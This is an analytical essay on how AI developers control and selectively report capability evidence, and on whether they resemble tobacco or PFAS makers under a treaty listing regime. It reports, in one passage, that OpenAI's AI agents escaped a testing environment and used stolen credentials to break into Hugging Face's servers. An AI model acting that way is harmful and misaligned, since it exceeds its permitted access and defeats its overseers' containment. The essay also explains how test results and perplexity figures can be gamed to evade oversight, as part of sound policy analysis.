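| Hiding who paid for an outside study | None in the chemical treaties | |
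| Spying on campaigners | None in the treaties | Victims can sue afterwards |

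## How AI developers control the evidence on what their models can do, 2023 to 2026

A treaty that listed AI models by what they can do would depend on test results, and developers produce or control most of those. Scientists could measure PFOS in polar bears without 3M's permission, but outsiders need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased AI model. Anyone can pay to test a released model, but usually only the developer knows how it did in earlier tests and how much more it can do without its safeguards.

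Since 2023, leading developers have voluntarily committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They publish many of the results in model reports, usually when they release a new model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and listed testing before release as one of the subjects on which the public lacks information.

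### Where the developer decides

Capability evidence means test results and other information showing what a model can do. A developer that wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus first has to choose a test. Multiple-choice questions are cheap and quick, but they measure knowledge rather than practical help. A trial comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it comes closer to the real danger but costs much more.

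Developers also adapt public tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and gives the example of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. For its report on its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic". That reason is sensible, but models tend to score lower on harder tests, so anyone who compares the result with published scores on the original test will underestimate the model.

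The developer then decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail a question it would answer with a search engine and a hundred attempts. A high score is good evidence of a capability unless the answers had leaked into the training data. But a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, and McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of model reports often cannot tell whether that is the case.

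Developers also choose which version of the model to test. Released models have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, so a version with safeguards may score close to zero on questions about viruses. That score helps predict what ordinary users will get, but it is little help in predicting what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues count reporting only results from versions with safeguards as a form of selective disclosure.

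The developer also chooses its external evaluators, the outside organisations that test a model or check the developer's evidence. It decides how long they have, what they can see and, once the results are in, what to publish. Under the proposed standard, developers would state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the result that would have ruled the danger out. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could describe a weak test and still meet it in full. Developers could give details that might help an attacker to an independent body instead of publishing them, and that body would add its own statement to the model report.

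Finally, most of the thresholds a model is judged against come from the developer's own safety policy, and the developer decides whether the model has crossed them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. Cotra is concerned with the danger of humans losing control of AI, for which no settled tests exist. An auditor can check a company's calculations, but cannot test its conclusion unless the company has stated what result would overturn it.

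### How selection changes a result

Suppose a treaty will list any model that scores 50 or more on some test, and a developer's model averages 55. Its score varies between test set-ups because of prompts, tools and luck, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of results fall between 50 and 60. The developer tries ten set-ups and reports only the lowest result.

If the results are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. That is 55 − 1.54 × 5, or about 47, and the model escapes listing. The highest lies equally far above the mean, at about 63. The developer could give the first figure to the treaty's review committee and the second to its customers, and both would be genuine results. The effect grows with the number of set-ups:

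| Set-ups tried | Lowest result, on average | Highest result, on average | Chance that the lowest is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 29% |
| 4 | 49.9 | 60.1 | 50% |
| 10 | 47.3 | 62.7 | 82% |
| 20 | 45.7 | 64.3 | 97% |

If a developer ran a single test, the result would fall below the threshold of 50 by chance about one time in six. If the committee had all ten results, it could average them. The average would have a standard error of about 1.6 and would fall below 50 less than one time in a thousand.

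Real set-ups have a lot in common, so their results would probably be partly correlated, and the developer would gain less from choosing among them than the example suggests. The average is the right figure only if the scores differ by chance. If one set-up scores 63 because it gives the model better tools, the committee should care about the highest result, because a criminal could use the same tools. Repeating the test with that set-up several times would show whether the score was a fluke.

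Developers can select evidence without intending to mislead. If staff look for errors whenever a score is alarmingly high but accept low scores without checking, they will correct more errors that raise scores than errors that lower them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a commercial ranking that began in 2023. Users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The ranking uses these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The press and the industry follow the ranking closely.

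*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the organisers let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at the same time and publish only the score they preferred. Of the private versions tested between January and March 2025, the researchers traced none to academic laboratories, 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for tasks with images.

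The researchers could not see how those private versions had scored, so they ran an experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. A developer that could discard the lower score would move past those four models without improving its own. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

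Two pairs of models are enough to show that selection can raise scores, but not to show how large the gain usually is. The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. More versions should bring a larger gain, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation.

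Private versions also collect users' questions, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while the developers of 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 29.7 per cent in total. The researchers then trained a model with and without Arena data. The model won 49.9 per cent of its contests on a closely related test when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mix, compared with 23.5 per cent without any. It improved little on other tasks. A developer can therefore raise a model's score a lot without making the model much better in general.

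Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies in the study, though several came from universities. They began investigating after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than its rivals' models. They disclose all this, and they accept that private testing has legitimate uses and that the organisers may have created the problem unintentionally, through a series of concessions to large developers. They want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

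Developers want high scores on a leaderboard, but they would want low scores on tests that decide whether a treaty covers their models. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Arena study and mention the tobacco industry as a warning, but they say only that similar problems might arise in safety testing in future. The Arena study is good evidence that developers select results when they gain from it and the rules allow it, but it contains no evidence that any developer has hidden a dangerous capability.

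### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, an external non-profit evaluator, examine its internal data. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, progress could compound and outpace safety work.

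Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR employees worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. By October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

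METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause.

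The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, or that other companies might have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

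A company that chose its own method could have used the same data to announce either that its progress had hardly changed or that it had nearly tripled. Because METR reported the whole range, readers can see how much the result depends on the method.

Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's overall judgement. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details it removed "could accelerate other AI developers".

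That is a serious reason, because a method for speeding up AI research is very valuable to competitors, and the danger METR was studying would grow if it spread. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had made the general case for withholding some information three weeks earlier. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

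This reason could cover nearly all the useful evidence, since whatever shows how research sped up may also show others how to do it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so the redactions are at least visible. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it. A treaty's review committee that received the published report would have to accept METR's judgement on this disputed evidence without seeing it.

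*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

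Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's findings appeared. Those findings contradicted part of what Anthropic had told the public, which makes it less likely that friendship had kept METR from criticizing the company. They do not resolve Gyges's point about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot remove the people examining it.

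### How Anthropic judged its own threshold

Anthropic's risk reports include an assessment of the danger from AI that automates research. In its February 2026 report, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey.

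In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had reported Claude automating a whole field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report. Outsiders had other evidence because the model was already on sale. They would have had much less if Anthropic had made the same argument about a model it used only internally.

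In the public version of its next report, published in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

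The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But someone who read only that sentence could not have told whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97, and would not have known that Anthropic was unsure whether the factor had already passed two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic did not immediately respond to their request for comment on METR's findings.

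Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its safety policy allows this, because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it.

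With this wording, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its July models had already crossed it. Acting on a forecast can be more cautious, because the company takes precautions before the danger arrives. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, because it depends on the company's plans and on models that nobody else has used. If a treaty's controls had depended on this threshold, they might have begun in July under METR's reading, but not until November under Anthropic's.

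### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

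Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and the company gave him no more details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. A letter from the three to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

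OpenAI disputed this account, saying an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* also reported the company's explanation.

Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that builds powerful AI needs confidentiality rules, and an employee can break one while doing safety work in good faith.

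Either way, the dismissals could make employees more guarded. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on staff interviews. An OpenAI employee who knows that Korbak lost his job after contact with METR, but not which message caused the problem, has reason to say as little as possible in such an interview. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

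OpenAI has continued to work with outside evaluators, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI says this fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible and praises the choice of partners. But in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz judges that the agreements fall short of that promise.

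### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

At the end of November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

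Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on a model's ability would set a minimum for its perplexity.

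The measure is a single number that changes smoothly, so companies could see a limit approaching. They can calculate it before release, and it does not depend on clever prompting. OpenAI had published its own record a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), using its own code as the text. From those data METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

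Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that it would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

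The objection about reinforcement learning is strong. A model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning can then make it much better at writing software without making it better at prediction. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could stop improving text prediction and spend its money on reinforcement learning. Its models would become more capable while their official perplexity stayed the same.

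A company could also change the perplexity figure directly. The developer of the model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.5 could add a step that averages each prediction with an even guess across 100,000 possible words. The right word would then get a probability of about 0.25, and the perplexity would double from 2 to about 4. The most likely word would stay the same, so a user who always takes that word would get the same text as before. An evaluator who could inspect the system would find the extra step, but a regulator who received only the figure would not.

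Developers can also influence the result by choosing which text to test on. A model may have seen public text in training, which makes it look better at prediction than it is. Private text avoids that problem, but then outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A limit would also have to specify the same text for every company, because a perplexity of 2 on one company's code is not comparable with a perplexity of 2 on another's.

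Kaplan works for a competitor that the limit would bind, which is a reason to check the objections but not to dismiss them. The post also shows a weakness in another possible measure, the computing power used in training. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A limit at 10^26 would have missed most of those models, including some that were more capable than any earlier model.

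Suppose governments restricted any developer whose models were improving at more than three times their earlier pace. By METR's figures, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, measured by benchmark tasks, and OpenAI's at about seven times, measured by prediction of OpenAI's own code. The rule would restrict only OpenAI, even though figures from different measures can't show which company is progressing faster. Using the same measure for both might reverse the result. Until Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in December, only Anthropic could work out how it would fare under OpenAI's measure, and it could do so before deciding whether to support that measure.

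## Whether AI developers resemble the earlier industries

AI developers control much of the evidence about their models, as 3M and DuPont did with PFAS. This gives them the means to delay a listing, but does not show that they would. People who compare them with tobacco companies point to developers' demands for more evidence before governments act and to their funding of academic research. Others reply that AI developers often publicise the dangers of their products, whereas cigarette makers denied the dangers of smoking for decades.

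### The deny-and-delay argument

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety precautions for the most advanced AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demands like these can follow what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation promotes research that casts doubt on the risk, then tells the public that nobody knows enough to act. They find this pattern in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

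The ozone debate only partly fits the pattern, because CFC makers paid for relevant research and DuPont backed an international limit before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole. The AI debate may also fit it only partly.

Casper and his co-authors print three statements without attribution to show how alike the arguments sound. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter about SB 1047. A reader would struggle to tell them apart. But the similarity is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone who sincerely found the evidence thin would use much the same words.

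Their point about who holds the evidence is harder to answer. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Companies also have a legal reason not to write about problems like this. Casper and his co-authors quote published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. If governments wait for proof, a company gains by not looking for dangers or not recording them.

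A high standard of evidence also favours action on risks that are easy to measure and have caused harm before. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, after nine successful flights had made engineers more likely to neglect warnings. An official who counted only observed harm would have judged the tenth launch safe.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report a risk assessment. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

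A treaty listing could require developers only to share information, as a Rotterdam Convention listing does for chemical exporters, or it could ban a class of models, as Annex A of the Stockholm Convention bans chemicals. Demanding conclusive proof of harm would make little sense for a duty to share information, but a government could reasonably ask for much more evidence before agreeing to a ban. A company's call for more evidence is therefore more suspicious when the company is opposing a duty to report than when it is opposing a ban.

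Some of the calls for evidence came from people with undisclosed company ties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" rules. Casper and his co-authors found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded technology firms. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. In a 2025 version of the argument, several of the authors disclosed company ties.

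The omission was a real fault, but it does not show that any company shaped the article. Fei-Fei Li and Bommasani, two of its five authors, went on to work on the expert report on AI that Newsom requested after his veto, Li as a co-lead and Bommasani as one of two lead writers. That report used the tobacco industry as a warning, which counts against the idea that a company influenced the article.

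Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but kept telling the public that the question was open. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. When the United States first required a health warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single mild sentence and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones. Bommasani and colleagues also report that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

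The California report drew two lessons from this history. Governments should require developers to publish information about their safety practices, and independent bodies should check it, because the tobacco companies distorted even evidence that was already public. This comes close to what Casper and his co-authors call process regulation, so the two sides differ less than their titles suggest. The report took no position on any particular bill. It also said it was not suggesting that AI companies shared the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and noted that many AI companies had published safety policies and acknowledged the need for transparency.

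### Company money in academic research

The best-known data on technology companies' funding of academics come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The paper searched the websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from fourteen large technology companies. It then widened the search to include company-funded doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past employment at those companies, including internships. It also looked separately at the 49 professors who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015.

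Many websites did not give enough information to tell whether a professor had ties, so the widely quoted percentages cover only the professors who could be classified. The last column below gives the possible range for each percentage if all the professors were included. The lower number assumes that none of the unclassified professors had a tie, and the upper number assumes that all of them did.

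| Professors and type of tie | Classified | Share of those with a tie | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 267, direct funding | 149 | 52% | 29 to 73% |
| All 267, any financial tie | 148 | 84% | 47 to 91% |
| 49 who wrote on AI ethics, direct funding | 33 | 58% | 39 to 71% |
| 49 who wrote on AI ethics, any financial tie | 33 | 97% | 65 to 98% |

The true figures are probably lower than those in the third column, because a single grant listed on a website was enough to count a professor as funded, while a "no" required a full list of the professor's funding. Even so, at least 65 per cent of the professors who wrote on AI ethics had some financial tie to the industry, though the tie may have been only an internship many years earlier.

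Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, since only lawsuits revealed what the tobacco companies intended. They also acknowledge that four elite universities do not represent the whole field. They worry that professors who depend on company grants will choose questions that companies like, even if nobody asks them to.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end. These shares are minimums because they include only funding that authors acknowledged. Company-funded papers were more likely to be highly cited and tended to cite one another.

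Counting authors' employers gives a larger figure. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that more than a third of the 2024 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, had at least one author from industry. This definition of a conflict of interest is loose, since a company engineer who describes a faster translation method has little to hide.

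Disclosure of industry ties has been studied most closely in research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined whether any author of 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that should have been disclosed under the journals' own rules.

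Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that articles with company ties were more common in research on why people share false news and less common in research on how platforms work. This pattern resembles the tobacco industry's choice of convenient research questions, but they say they cannot show that funding caused it. The study concerns social networks, not AI models, although at least three of the four companies also develop AI.

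These studies measure who pays, who publishes and who gets cited, but none tests whether company-funded researchers are more likely than others to find an AI model safe. For passive smoking, Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of reviewers with and without industry ties, which is why the funding effect there is so well established. The conditions for such an effect exist for AI models, but nobody has yet shown its size or even its direction. The direction isn't obvious, because a sponsor might prefer a finding that its model is safe or one that it is extremely capable.

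### Why the comparison may fail

Many people who ask for better evidence have no product to protect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and his co-authors quote, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from AI that matches human abilities, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. They want policymakers not to act on speculative figures. Their statistical argument is open to dispute, but tobacco executives' private memos are not evidence against it.

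Acting early can also fail. A limit on the computing power used in training once looked like a sensible precaution, but it could have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which defends a duty to regulate, describes its opponents' view that the threat is remote, regulation would deprive people of real benefits, and governments should wait until regulators know more. Waiting is a good policy if the harm would be gradual or reversible. CFC makers also assumed this about damage to the ozone layer, and that assumption was the weakest part of their case.

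At least one leading AI developer has rejected waiting for proof, which cigarette makers and DuPont argued for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but concludes that for severe harms, waiting for conclusive evidence "is not a viable option".

Developers also publicise dangers that the earlier industries would have hidden. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, analysed OpenAI's public documents and found that talk of safety and risk dominated them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. DuPont, by contrast, withheld most of what it knew about PFOA.

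A warning can be good for business, because a model that might help build a weapon sounds as if it could also help discover a drug. Warnings about future models are especially easy to make, because a developer can say that AI may soon become dangerous and still maintain that the model it sells today is safe enough. Only the second statement would matter to a review committee. Anthropic's November 2026 statement about its own research threshold was also based on future models. Still, a company that has published alarming test results would find it hard to tell a treaty committee later that the danger is imaginary.

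Some critics accuse certain AI developers of the reverse of manufactured doubt: exaggerating the risks to win rules that suit large companies and burden smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not make that accusation, but argues that leading AI firms could come to dominate a central regulator, even without corruption. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol shows that a company can want a treaty for commercial reasons and still be right about the danger. Deliberate exaggeration is as hard to prove as manufactured doubt, because both depend on what executives privately believe. A review committee would have to check a developer's alarming evidence as carefully as its reassuring evidence.

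Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. Bing Chat's users discovered for themselves that it made threats, so Microsoft could keep only the explanation private. By contrast, for decades hardly anyone outside the industry suspected that PFAS were harmful.

The most important difference may be the lack of internal documents. The case against tobacco and PFAS companies rests on documents in which their staff described harms that the companies publicly denied. In 2021 Abdalla and Abdalla noted that no lawsuit had opened technology companies' files in the same way. Since then, leaks have exposed some of Meta's. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress. The employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of the risks its virtual reality headsets posed to children, and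 that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

Those documents concern headsets and social media. As of December 2026, no comparable archive appears to show an AI developer publicly denying a dangerous capability that it was privately certain of. In the nearest case, which is milder, Anthropic's public report on how much AI was speeding up its research left out doubts that the private version contained.

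The absence of an archive of internal papers is weak evidence in the developers' favour. Brown & Williamson's papers began to circulate about forty years after the tobacco companies met to plan their response, and most leading AI developers are less than twenty years old.

### How companies argue against AI rules

Companies that oppose AI rules often do so without disputing the danger. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies gain influence over regulation and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. Tobacco companies relied on similar economic and political arguments when governments negotiated the tobacco treaty.

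The count measures what journalists reported, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. But their result agrees with an earlier set of interviews. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, thirteen advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information.

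If AI developers were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical material, as tobacco companies did when the EPA assessed second-hand smoke, the signs should appear in their written comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for these signs in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. Each of the 40 had led to some government response, and together they had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text left 2,664, of which 709 came from businesses.

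The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, laws, government documents and websites. They estimated how many citations each kind of commenter would include in a comment of the same length, allowing for organisations that commented more than once. In the table, a business comment counts as 1.

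| Commenter | Citations of all kinds | Citations of research articles |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, and mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations. Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 42 per cent of the research that commenters cited. Businesses were no more likely than others to rely on preprints once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

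Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. Preprints made up 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 39 per cent for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little evidence that industry captures regulators through information. They also see a contradiction in companies calling for evidence-based policy while submitting little evidence themselves, and they think such calls may be a delaying tactic.

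The finding is evidence against a repeat of the tobacco campaign in this setting. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because a company would cite little whether it had withheld an alarming test or had nothing to hide. The study could also have missed relevant evidence, since the researchers excluded extra attachments, where a company might have put its own data, and did not examine what the cited websites contained or how commenters used their sources. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and hearings, which leave fewer citations to count.

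### What the differences mean for a listing

The speed of change in AI would make delay easier. The Stockholm Convention took about four years to list each group of PFAS, and the chemicals did not change in that time. An AI model may have several successors in four years, so a one-year deferral, which did no harm in the case of chlorpyrifos, could outlast the model's commercial life. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also names rapid innovation, along with companies' superior information and concentrated resources, among the conditions that help an industry dominate its regulators. A treaty could reduce the problem by listing capabilities instead of named models. Fast progress may also help regulators by exposing false denials. If a developer says that no model can do something, a rival may release one that does it within months.

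Delay would also be easier because much of the feared harm has not happened, whereas smokers were already dying when cigarette makers asked for more proof. An objector to an AI listing could ask for evidence of an actual attack or accident, much as CFC makers asked for a measured loss of ozone. The success of this demand would depend on the listing criteria. If they referred to what a model can do, test results would be enough, even if no one had been harmed.

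A government cannot nominate a model for listing if it does not know the model exists, so unreleased models give developers the same advantage that PFAS makers had before outside scientists began to study the chemicals. Universities cannot build equivalent models to study instead, since industry produced 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Releasing a model removes much of this advantage and makes delay harder. A developer that wanted to avoid a listing would therefore have a reason to keep its most capable model for internal use, though it would give up the sales.

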